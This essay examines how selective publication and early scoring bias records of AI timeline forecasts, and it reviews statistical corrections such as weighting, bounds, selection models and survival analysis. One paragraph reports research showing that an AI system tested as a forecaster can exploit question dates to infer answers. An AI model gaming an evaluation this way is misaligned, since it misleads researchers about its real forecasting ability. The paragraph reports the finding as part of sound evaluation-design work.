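The indirect evidence is mixed on whether people with long or short timelines publish later. Pessimistic stock analysts are slow to publish, which, like Sandberg's remark about reluctant pessimists, suggests that long timelines would appear later. But the AI forecasts known to have been published late often gave early dates, including most of the forecasts in Ord's exercise and the one in Davidson's report. If people with short timelines were slower to publish, the example would be reversed, and recent years would lack short timelines.

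A survey could measure the delay by asking people when they first held roughly their present view and when, if ever, they first stated it in public. As in the Sydney study, the calculation would have to include people who had not yet published, or the slowest would again be missing. People who have changed their minds may also forget when they did. It would be more reliable to record researchers' timelines privately on a known date, with their permission, and then note when each researcher published one, but this would take about as long as the delays being measured.

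## Which forecasts get scored first, and whom does that favour?

A published forecast may go unscored for years. Suppose a platform asks in 2025 whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030. If AI reaches it in 2026, the platform resolves the question as Yes and scores everyone who answered. If AI doesn't reach it, the platform can't resolve the question as No until the end of 2030. Before then, the only scored questions of this kind are about milestones AI has already reached. This favours forecasters with short timelines, because they gave those milestones higher probabilities.

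Forecasts that name a single year have the opposite problem. Anyone can see that a forecast of human-level AI in 2025 was wrong, but one that names 2060 can go unchallenged for decades.

### A perfect forecaster who looks too cautious

Suppose AI has a 30% chance of reaching each of 100 independent milestones within five years. If the rate is constant, its chance of reaching a given milestone within *t* years is 1 − 0.7^(*t*/5), which is 13% after two years.

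A perfect forecaster gives every milestone a 30% chance, and a reckless one gives every milestone 90%. On average, their records develop like this:

| Years since the forecasts | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Brier score of the perfect forecaster | Brier score of the reckless forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

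After two years, 13of the questions have been scored. All 13 events happened, and the perfect forecaster had given each a 30% chance. She looks far too cautious, while the reckless forecaster looks brilliant. The reckless forecaster keeps the better score until the deadline, when the 70 events that did not happen are scored too.

Most real records mix old questions with new ones, which reduces the error. If someone adds 100 such milestones every year, 57% of the resolved ones will be Yes when the oldest batch is five years old and 37% when it is ten years old, while the correct figure is 30% throughout. The error is largest in records that are young or growing quickly, as many records of AI forecasts are.

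### Lehmann's simulation and the Metaculus data

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) named this error. One of its examples is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the U.S. Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. The forecasts run until 2038, so nobody can yet count the places that will have had no such earthquake, and counting only the earthquakes so far makes the forecast probabilities look too low.

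Lehmann also simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution for when it would happen and a randomly chosen deadline. His simulated forecaster knew every distribution and always gave the correct probability that the event would happen by its deadline. At the first nine of ten evenly spaced checks, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied. The frequency of events matched the forecasts only at the last check, when every deadline had passed.

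He then looked for the bias in Metaculus data from August 2024, which contained 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions. Of these questions, 35 had deadlines that had not yet passed. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had already done. For a given forecast, including the 35 questions raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points.

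Lehmann treats all 35 as events that had happened, so adding them can only raise the frequency. The size of the increase is also about what you would expect from simple arithmetic. If 30% of the other 1,983 events happened, adding these 35 raises the frequency to 31.2%. The new finding is that just 1.7% of the questions can visibly change how well calibrated forecasters look.

The share can be much larger among questions about AI. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen, only seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than forecasters had expected, and five came before a date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of happening. Taken alone, these seven suggest that forecasters badly underestimated AI, but the analysis notes the selection effect and also looks at the forecasts for all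 41 questions. Forecasters had given four of the events a 25% to 50% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and one of the four had happened. That result is consistent with the forecasts, although four questions are too few to prove much.

### When the bias hides overconfidence

When an analyst includes questions that aren't yet due, Lehmann's bias makes forecasts look too low, so it can partly hide the inflated forecasts that impatience seems to cause on Metaculus. *Time preference effects in forecasting*, which Lehmann wrote with Yannick Hoga, measured this inflation on questions whose outcomes had to be known by August 2024. Of the events given a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a fixed date happened, compared with 17.1% of those that could happen early. When an event that could happen early had a true chance of 70%, the average forecaster in their analysis gave it about 79%.

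Hoga and Lehmann also work out how far an impatient forecaster would exaggerate. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p*, the chance that it happens early is *e*, and the forecaster values an early score 1 + *r* times as much as a later one. The forecast that gives the best expected Brier score, as the forecaster values it, is:

(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

For one of the 100 milestones, *p* is 0.30, and the chance that AI reaches it in the first two years is 0.13. If the forecaster values a score in those years 50% more than a later one, *r* is 0.5 and the best forecast is about 34%, compared with 30% if every score arrived at the deadline.

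Besides impatience, a tendency to overestimate how often things change may help explain the errors. Forecasters gave chances that were too high when a question asked whether something would happen, and too low when it asked whether something would *not* happen. Hoga and Lehmann think a cognitive bias is unlikely to produce this reversal, but people who overestimate change would make both errors. Either way, long-range forecasts could be worse. Half of the forecasts in the data looked no more than 118 days ahead, and most of the site's long-range forecasts had no outcome yet.

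### Two remedies and what they cost

Lehmann's simplest remedy is to score only questions whose scheduled resolution dates have passed, even if others have already resolved. This rule discards only 35 of the 2,018 questions in the Metaculus data, but it leaves none of the 100 milestones to score for five years. Most forecasts of advanced AI have distant deadlines, so the rule would discard many of the forecasts that readers care about most.

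Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters need the same rule, because a system can exploit the bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, since a visitor from 2035 couldn't yet know that it was no. An AI system that knows when its test takes place can reason the same way. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, the date gave away the answers to at least 10% of the questions. They recommend keeping only questions for which researchers could verify every possible answer by the time of the test, and acknowledge that this leaves fewer questions in a field that already has too few.

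Lehmann prefers to collect a probability distribution over dates. The perfect forecaster could say that each milestone has a 7% chance of being reached within one year, 13% within two and 30% within five. After two years, anyone could check the 13% against the 13 milestones reached and see that she was right.

Distributions take more work to collect, and they can be checked only for dates that have already passed. Two forecasters may both give an event a 13% chance of happening within two years, but give it 30% and 60% within five. After two years they have the same score, and their disagreement about the later years is still untested.

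If a forecast gives only a probability and a deadline, a collector can fill in the rest of the curve by assuming the event is equally likely every year. That assumption is risky for AI. In mid-January 2026, a blogger chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She scored all ten in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed to play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and to solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two other tasks, making a simple visual novel and writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, were debatable. The remaining six could not count as failures until December. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

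Her forecasts imply five successes by the end of the year. At a constant rate, about 3.7 would have come by mid-August, so two clear successes and two debatable ones are roughly what she should have expected. But AI improves during the year, and if she had expected most of the successes in the autumn, four by August would be faster than she expected. Her forecasts gave no dates within the year, so readers can't tell which comparison is right. She also considered how close AI seemed to managing the other tasks, which a count of successes leaves out.

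### Lists of missed deadlines

Many AI forecasts name one year and no probability. Suppose five people made forecasts in 2000, and human-level AI arrives in 2031:

| Forecast | How it looks in 2026 | Error once AI arrives in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Missed | 21 years too early |
| 2020 | Missed | 11 years too early |
| 2030 | Not yet due | 1 year too early |
| 2045 | Not yet due | 14 years too late |
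| 2060 | Not yet due | 29 years too late |

In 2026, a list of failed forecasts would include only the two with the earliest dates. The 2060 forecast is the worst of the five, but no one can show that it was too late until AI arrives.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an online list of 23 predictions by well-known people, follows this pattern. It covers statements made since 1950 and includes only those whose deadlines had passed by August 28, 2026. Most of the predictions put progress too early. The list includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as an example of someone too pessimistic. A forecast like his can appear on such a list only after a machine has done what he doubted it could do.

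jessicata's collection for 2025 also contains several forecasts of fast progress that failed when the year ended. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which jessicata marked "mostly false." The programmer Victor Taelin had been willing to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. jessicata marked both forecasts false, but McLau had allowed a 40% chance of that result. His Brier score is 0.36, compared with 1 for someone who had been certain.

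The same caution applies to people who name the year by which they think AI will more likely than not have arrived. Even if they are perfectly calibrated, the events they forecast this way will come after the named year about half the time. The forecaster in Ord's exercise whose median was 2024 gave AGI an even chance of coming later, so its absence in 2025 is only mild evidence against the forecast.

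Current AGI forecasts will also expire in order, earliest date first. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of the essay series of that name, lists dates from several forecasters. Elon Musk's latest date for AGI is the end of 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essays, had called 2027 "strikingly plausible." The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI in about a decade. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2040, Musk could be listed as a failed forecaster about ten years before Karpathy.

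These lists can make short-timeline forecasters as a group look unusually unreliable. They are good evidence that particular people were wrong, and a person's repeated failures are a reason to doubt their next date. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions looked much like past predictions that had failed, with AI most often predicted 15 to 25 years ahead. But short-range predictions are the first that can be shown to have failed, so the failed group could not yet include dates that will turn out to be too late.

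### Grading *AI 2027* before 2027

A forecast can be scored early if it describes what should happen along the way. *AI 2027* appeared on April 3, 2025, and describes progress in stages. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) had compared it with events by mid-July, about 13% of the way from publication to June 2027, when the scenario's leading company has AI that fully improves itself.

The group behind the scenario published its own assessment in February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It measured the pace of progress, where 1 means that AI is advancing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65, although most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The results for individual measures varied widely:

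| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The overall figure depends on how the group combined the measures. Averages across categories ranged from 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was also hard to grade. It was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had originally published, which contained an error.

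Later in 2026, the group revised the overall figure to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The new assessment dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and for computing power in late 2025, where it had mostly done well. Because the two assessments cover different predictions, the higher figure alone doesn't show that AI progress had sped up.

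The group calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach the point in mid-2027 where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group changed its forecasts again after a report from METR, which measures AI capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi describes this change as one of several toward shorter timelines. He agreed with the direction but, unlike the group, thought that AI able to fully automate AI research probably wouldn't arrive in 2027.

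These grades assess a scenario, not a forecast of the most likely year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less likely story in exchange for more detail. Measuring the pace of progress suits such a scenario better than counting every wrong detail as a failed forecast. It can also show whether progress was slower or faster than the scenario. But in February the group doubted that even the evidence available at the end of 2026 would settle whether the scenario's final, rapid stage would begin in 2027.

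People who expect slow progress can make forecasts that are just as easy to score, but they may have to wait longer for credit. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is by a blogger who thought *AI 2027* was far off the mark and had imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027. He realized that this wouldn't count unless he published his own predictions. One was that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of that year. He can't be proved right until the year ends, though a breakthrough could prove him wrong sooner.

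### Where each effect dominates

The two effects favor opposite groups, and the form of a record determines which is stronger:

| Record | What people can score early | Who looks too good |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about milestones, scored as they resolve | Milestones that AI has reached | Short-timeline forecasters |
| Single years for the arrival of AGI | Years that have passed without it | Long-timeline forecasters |
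| Distributions over dates | Every curve, up to the present | Neither group |
| Yes-or-no questions, scored only after their deadlines | Nothing | Neither group |

For AGI, missed deadlines are the only source of bias so far, because no forecast has yet proved too late. For narrower milestones, such as benchmark scores, surprisingly-early bias is the greater risk when someone scores questions as they resolve. Lehmann notes that Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, so the bias is more likely to mislead people who download the data and calculate their own scores.

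The same person can benefit from one effect and suffer from the other. Someone who expected AGI in 2025 and gave high chances to many benchmark results by 2030 would look foolish on a list of missed deadlines but impressive in a table of questions resolved by 2026. Neither record would fairly test that person's judgement.

A collection avoids both effects if all its forecasts cover the same short period and are graded at the end of it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It grades forecasts of slow and fast progress at the same time, but its record covers only short-range forecasts.

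## How can a collection be corrected for forecasts that never appeared?

Waiting for deadlines makes scoring fairer only for published forecasts. To correct for unpublished ones, a collector has to estimate what is missing. People who study AI forecasts have suggested some simple precautions. Statisticians and economists have developed more formal methods for dealing with unanswered surveys and unpublished research. No published study seems to have applied those methods to AI timelines, though one may exist.

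An invented group of 100 forecasters shows how each method would work. Each person has a year in mind for human-level AI, and people with later dates are less likely to publish:

| Date | People who hold it | Chance of publishing | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 2045 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| 2080 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| All | 100 | | 30 |

The median of the 30 published dates is 2030, but the median for the whole group is 2045. Of the published forecasts, 67% put AI before 2040, compared with 40% for the whole group.

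### Advice for collectors of AI forecasts

AI Impacts (2015, last revised 2017) advises collectors who record statements that AI will arrive before some date to also record statements that it won't. It advises readers to trust surveys somewhat more than public statements, and to assume that the median of public statements is too early by less than a decade, roughly the gap it had measured.

A reader could apply the last piece of advice by adding nine years to every published date. In the example, this moves the median from 2030 to 2039, closer to the true median of 2045. But the share of forecasts that put AI before 2040 stays at 67%, because the 20 forecasts of 2030 become forecasts of 2039. Moving the published dates can't make up for the missing forecasters. The nine-year allowance also comes from a few small groups, and mostly from forecasts made between 2000 and 2012, when the pressures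 on forecasters were probably different.

AI Impacts also matched each survey to public statements from similar people. A collector can use the same idea to correct the mix of groups in a record, by weighting each group's statements to match its share of the field. Among the statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, so AGI researchers made 45% of the researchers' statements. If they were 10% of the field, each of their statements should count as 0.22 of a statement and each of the others as 1.63. The combined median would then move away from the AGI researchers' median of 2033 and toward the other researchers' median of 2051. This corrects for one group making more statements for its size than another, but not for people within a group who keep quiet because of the dates they expect.

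Some collectors look for missing views themselves. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a collection on an online forum, began with a list of well-known people, and its compiler searched for recent predictions by each of them. Many had made none. The predictions found leaned heavily toward short timelines, and the compiler, a newcomer to the AI safety community, suspected that the search had favored people who held such views. The compiler then looked for the views of the economist Robin Hanson.

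Adding one person's forecast can widen the range of a collection but rarely moves its median. In the example, a collector would have to find 11 more people with late dates to move the median from 2030 to 2045. The collector must also decide when to stop looking, and is likely to stop when the collection matches their own idea of balance.

### Weighting each forecast by its chance of appearing

If a collector knows how likely each person was to publish, inverse-probability weighting can correct the record. Each published forecast counts as one divided by its chance of publication, *p*. The estimated share of people who expect AI by a given year is:

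(sum of 1/*p* for published forecasts up to that year) / (sum of 1/*p* for all published forecasts)

The delay weights for late forecasts work the same way. Here, each forecast of 2030 has a weight of 2, each forecast of 2045 a weight of 5, and each forecast of 2080 a weight of 10. The weighted totals are 40, 40 and 20, so the median returns to 2045.

Weighting works only if everyone has some chance of publishing, because a group that never publishes leaves no forecasts to weight. Even in the example, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 people who expect AI in 2080 will publish, in which case the weighted record would contain no date later than 2045.

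A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. The table shows four sets of probabilities that would each produce exactly the same 30 published forecasts from a group of 100:

| Chance of publishing 2030, 2045 and 2080 | People estimated to hold each date | Share expecting AI by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4, 4 in 5, 1 in 5 | 80, 10, 10 | 80% | 2030 |
| 3 in 10 for everyone | 67, 27, 7 | 67% | 2030 |
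| 1 in 2, 1 in 5, 1 in 10 | 40, 40, 20 | 40% | 2045 |
| Certain, 2 in 5, 1 in 30 | 20, 20, 60 | 20% | 2080 |

The published forecasts give no reason to prefer any row. An anonymous survey could supply the probabilities, but its answers would show what the group believed without weighting. The estimated probabilities would mainly be useful for correcting other or later collections, if people's habits had stayed the same.

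Survey organizations usually estimate the chance of a response from characteristics they can observe, such as age or occupation. In the notation of Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, these characteristics are *w*, and a typical weight is:

P(response) / P(response given *w*)

The weights give the right answer if respondents and nonrespondents with the same characteristics hold the same views on average. Statisticians then call the nonresponse ignorable. Nobody can test this condition using the survey alone, because nonrespondents' views are unknown.

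Suppose that half of the 100 forecasters work in industry and half in universities, with the same mix of dates and the same chances of publishing in each half, and that 15 people from each half publish. A collector who weights by workplace will give everyone the same weight and still find that 67% expect AI by 2040. Horowitz and Manski prove that weighting leaves the result unchanged whenever the characteristics behind the weights are unrelated to the answers among the people who responded. They suggest this as one reason so many researchers report that weighting made little difference. So if weighting a collection of AI forecasts changes nothing, that doesn't show the record was fair.

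Weights can also make an estimate worse. Horowitz and Manski used an American survey that had tried to reach a random sample of 6,812 young people in 1979 and follow them every year. In 1991, 5,556 of them reported whether they were working, and 78.0% of those were employed. The survey's own weights raised the estimate to 79.6%, which could be right only if 86.7% of the missing people were employed. But other researchers had found that people who left the survey had lower employment rates beforehand than people who stayed. The survey's designers had intended the weights for a larger sample, but researchers often applied them to this one.

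The same check works for any corrected figure for AI forecasts. In the example, an estimate that 40% of the group expect AI by 2040 implies that 29% of the 70 silent people do, and an estimate of 60% implies that 57% do. Readers may find it easier to judge whether those percentages for the silent people are plausible than to judge a set of weights.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the silent

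Horowitz and Manski's alternative is to calculate every answer that the missing data allow. If *r* is the share of people who publish and *s* is the share of published forecasts that put AI before 2040, the true share must lie between:

*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit assumes that none of the silent people expect AI by 2040, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. In the example, *r* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.67, so the true share is between 20% and 90%. This range must include the true figure of 40%, but it also includes the misleading 67%. The same calculation gave the range of 7.5% to 92.5% for a survey with a 15% response rate.

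For the employment survey, in which only 18% of answers were missing, the bounds were 63.6% and 82.1%. Allowing for sampling error widened the range only slightly, to between 62.3% and 83.1%. A larger sample would have removed that extra margin but would not have narrowed the original range. Likewise, collecting 300 forecasts from 1,000 people with the same habits would leave the range at 20% to 90%.

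When more than half of a group gives no forecast, as happened here, the group's median could be any date. If all 70 people who gave no forecast expected AI in 2028, the median would be 2028, and if they all expected it in 2150, it would be 2150.

The bounds also require a count of the silent people, which a truncated record doesn't provide. If the same 30 forecasts had come from 1,000 people instead of 100, the bounds would be 2% and 99%. A collector therefore has to start with a list of people, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and look for each person's forecasts.

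Horowitz and Manski present the bounds as common ground for researchers who disagree about what to assume. Those willing to assume more can narrow them. If people who expect AI by 2040 are at least as likely to publish as everyone else, the true share can't exceed the published share, so the range shrinks to between 20% and 67%. A reader can also ask how large the difference in publication rates would have to be to change the conclusion. If people who expect AI by 2040 are *k* times as likely to publish as the others, the true share in this example is 2/(2 + *k*):

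| How many times as likely to publish | True share expecting AI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 29% |

Most published forecasts predict AI by 2040, but correcting for selective publication removes that majority if people with earlier dates are more than *k* = 2 times as likely to publish as people with later dates. The correct value of *k* here is 3, but readers who can't agree on a value may still agree on whether it is above 2.

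### Following the same forecasters

Missing forecasts also make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed. Suppose nobody in the group of 100 changes their mind over the next year, but 11 more of the people who expect AI in 2045 publish their forecasts. The median of the published dates would then jump from 2030 to 2045.

*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about the American economy. In early 2008, the survey's organizers announced that forecasters expected the economy to grow at a rate of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Fifty forecasters had answered the new survey and 48 the old one, but only 42 had answered both. Some of the apparent drop could have come from pessimists replacing optimists.

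Missing forecasts could matter because forecasters tend to keep their outlook. Engelberg and colleagues found that those who expected relatively high inflation in one survey tended to expect it a year later, and that those who were unusually sure of themselves tended to remain so for years. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 34 people answered each survey, and about nine of them didn't answer four quarters later. The organizers didn't know why some forecasters failed to answer, but guessed that workload and vacations were among the reasons.

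Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters or, when comparing two surveys, at least including only those who answered both. This restriction made almost no difference to the results for typical inflation forecasts, but it sometimes reversed the results for uncertainty. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, forecasters as a whole seemed to become less sure about inflation, while those who had answered both surveys became more sure.

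They also calculated bounds that included people who had answered only one of the two surveys. They assumed that none of these people had changed their view by more than the largest change among people who had answered both. This assumption is weaker than assuming that people miss surveys at random, and it gives narrower bounds than making no assumption.

A collector of AI timelines could easily follow the same people from year to year. In the example, this would correctly show no change among the 30 original publishers, but their median would still be 2030. People also eventually stop taking part. When the economic survey's staff considered forming a panel of people who had answered every survey between early 1999 and mid-2004, they found that nobody had.

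### Random invitations and Heckman's model

The economist James Heckman developed a selection model that tries to estimate what silent people think from the way people decide whether to speak. It has one equation for the date a person holds and another for whether the person publishes it, and allows hidden influences on the two to be related. If those influences follow bell curves, then:

mean published date = μ + βλ

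Here μ is the mean date for everyone, including people who didn't publish. The number β measures how closely dates and publication are linked, and is negative if people with late dates tend not to publish. λ depends only on the share of people who publish, Φ(*z*), which is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*. It equals φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. λ is 1.16 when 30% of people publish and 0.64 when 60% do, and falls to zero when everyone does.

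The 30 published forecasts have a mean of 2037.3, so μ + 1.16β = 2037.3. Many combinations of μ and β satisfy this equation, so the collector needs a second equation, which can come from anything that makes people more likely to publish without affecting the dates they forecast. A randomly assigned invitation to publish is a good candidate, because who receives it doesn't depend on their forecast.

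Suppose the collector finds a second group of 100 people with the same views, and chance decides that this group will be offered a fee to publish:

| | Publish 2030 | Publish 2045 | Publish 2080 | Total | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not invited | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 | 2037.3 |
| Invited | 32 | 20 | 8 | 60 | 2041.7 |

The mean forecast is more than four years later when more people publish, which is evidence that those who needed persuading expect later dates. The second equation is μ + 0.64β = 2041.7. Solving the two equations gives β = −8.4 and μ = 2047, close to the true mean of 2046. The estimate is slightly off because the example doesn't follow bell curves exactly.

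Invitations also help people who distrust the model, because they narrow the bounds on the share expecting AI by 2040. With 60 forecasts out of 100, the range is 32% to 72%, down from 20% to 90%.

The correction assumes that the invitation doesn't change what people believe. Someone paid to write about their timeline may think about it more carefully and settle on a different year, and an invitation that mentions a well-known early forecast may influence the answers. To estimate the views of the 40 people who stayed silent even when offered a fee, the model also assumes that the pattern among those who were persuaded continues among those who weren't.

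Economists have tested this kind of design where they could check the answer. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the payments for taking part in a survey about the labor market. They had official records for the whole population, which showed large differences between people who took part and people who didn't. Their model, which allows for two kinds of hidden difference in people's willingness to answer, came closer to the truth than the other methods they tried. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a simpler model for researchers who have less data, and notes that Dutz and colleagues' model needs repeated attempts to collect answers as well as random payments.

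Surveys of AI researchers already provide some of the information needed for a correction. For example, Grace and colleagues tried offering respondents $50. If recipients of the offer were chosen at random, comparing their forecast dates with those of the other respondents would test whether reluctant respondents expect AI later, although such small groups could reveal only a large difference. To study publication itself, researchers would have to offer payment for public forecasts to a random group.

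Without an invitation or something similar, the model depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*, Hayes and Levine (2000) assumed that stock analysts' published earnings forecasts came from a bell curve with part of it cut off, and found the complete curve that best fitted the part they could see. Their estimates of earnings were more accurate and less biased than the mean or median of the published forecasts.

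Companies report their earnings, so Hayes and Levine could check that the assumption had helped. The assumption suits AI timelines less well. Forecast dates can't be earlier than the present but can be centuries away, and some people answer "never", so the full set of dates probably doesn't form a bell curve. The example also has no sharp cutoff, since two of the 20 people with the latest dates published.

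### Borrowing from studies of unpublished research

Researchers who combine the results of many studies, a practice called meta-analysis, have their own methods for dealing with results that never appeared. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, start from a formula for how selection distorts what readers see. If *f*(*x*) is how often studies of a certain effect produce the result *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of publishing that result, published results follow:

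*f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / (average chance of publication)

Andrews and Kasy estimate *p*(*x*), the chance that a result *x* is published, from replications, in which another team repeats a published experiment. Some experiments produce a large effect the first time and a small one the second, while others do the reverse. If the chance of publishing the original study didn't depend on its result, the two patterns would be equally common. If the first pattern is ten times as common, large effects were ten times as likely to be published. Using replications in economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

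Someone could try a similar comparison for AI forecasts by pairing each person who published with a randomly chosen member of the group, who gives a date in private. On average, 8 pairs would combine a published 2030 with a private 2045, and 3.2 would combine a published 2045 with a private 2030. The ratio of these counts is 2.5, the same as the ratio of the publication rates for 2030 (50%) and 2045 (20%). By a similar calculation, people are twice as likely to publish 2045 as 2080.

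From these ratios of 5 to 2 to 1, the collector can recover the correct shares and the median, but not the number of people who stayed silent, because halving everyone's chance of publishing would leave the ratios unchanged. The method also fails if people with late dates refuse to give them privately. If they do answer, the collector again has a fair sample of opinion, and the ratios are mainly useful for correcting other collections. Asking only the people who published forecasts for their dates again wouldn't help, since most would repeat the same date.

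Andrews and Kasy's second method needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones. If publication doesn't depend on results, the imprecise studies' results should be more scattered but otherwise similar. They estimated that studies finding a statistically significant negative effect of minimum wages on employment were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. For studies of whether deworming makes children heavier, they estimated that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that significance made no difference.

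Timelines lack the information this method uses. A study reports a standard error, which measures how far its result might be off by chance, but someone who says 2045 usually reports no such figure. Even a full distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the future, not the random error in an experiment. Studies of the same effect are also attempts to measure one quantity, while two forecasters who give different dates may have accurately reported different beliefs.

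An older method called trim and fill could push AI timelines in the wrong direction. In its usual form, an analyst plots the results of studies against their precision and expects them to spread evenly around the average. If one side has too many, the analyst assumes that studies are missing from the other side and adds mirror images of the extra ones. The published dates in the example cluster at 2030, with eight at 2045 and two at 2080. Making them symmetrical around 2030 would add eight forecasts of 2015 and two of 1980. This would move the mean from 2037 to 2030, away from the true mean of 2046.

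Forecast dates would be skewed even if every forecast were published, because there is more room for late dates than for early ones. An analyst who treats asymmetry as a sign of missing forecasts will therefore find bias even in an unbiased record.

### Using predictions that AI will not arrive

Reverse predictions are a more promising source because people have already published them. Each one is a censored forecast, which means that its date is incomplete. Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. If a patient is alive when a trial ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived past that day.

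Suppose that 15 of the silent forecasters with late dates state publicly that AI will not arrive by 2040, bringing the number of published views to 45. Ignoring the new statements leaves the share expecting AI by 2040 at 67%. Recording them as forecasts of 2040 is worse because it raises that share to 78%.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical research, uses the statements for what they do reveal. It works forward through the dates, and at each one it divides the number of people who name that date by the number whose date could still be that late. The share whose dates are later still is:

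S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all dates up to *t*

Here *d* is the number who name a date and *n* is the number still left just before it.

| Date | Still left (*n*) | Name this date (*d*) | Share with later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 45 | 20 | 1 − 20/45 = 56% |
| 2045 | 10 | 8 | 56% × (1 − 8/10) = 11% |
| 2080 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The 15 people who spoke only about 2040 count among the 45 through 2040 and then drop out. The share expecting AI by 2040 falls to 44%, close to the true 40%, and the median moves to 2045.

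In effect, the method divides the 15 people among the later dates in the same proportions as people who named one, so 12 go to 2045 and three to 2080. This assumes that people who say "not by 2040" have the same spread of later dates as everyone else who expects AI after 2040. That assumption could easily be wrong, because people who bother to deny an early date may be especially skeptical, and some may think AI will never arrive. The method would then include these people but assign them dates that are too early.

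AI Impacts looked for two years in each statement in the MIRI dataset, the earliest year in which AI is likely and the latest year in which it is unlikely. These years suit this kind of analysis. If a statement gives only the first, the person's date for AI is that year or earlier, and if it gives only the second, the date is later than that year.

Turnbull's method combines both kinds of statement. Suppose nine more people say only that AI will exist by 2060, which could mean either 2030 or 2045. The Kaplan–Meier result assigns 20 people to each of those dates, so the analyst starts by splitting the nine evenly between them. The new totals change the best way to divide all the vague statements, so the analyst divides them again and repeats this until the totals settle, here at about 24 people for 2030, 26 for 2045 and four for 2080.

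Someone could try this on the old dataset without collecting new data, and it would add Kapor's side of the Turing test bet, which the original comparison excluded. But it can recover only the views of people who said something. The other silent forecasters in the example remain missing, and the four people the method assigns to 2080 are still only 7% of the total, when the true share is 20%.

### Silence as a signal

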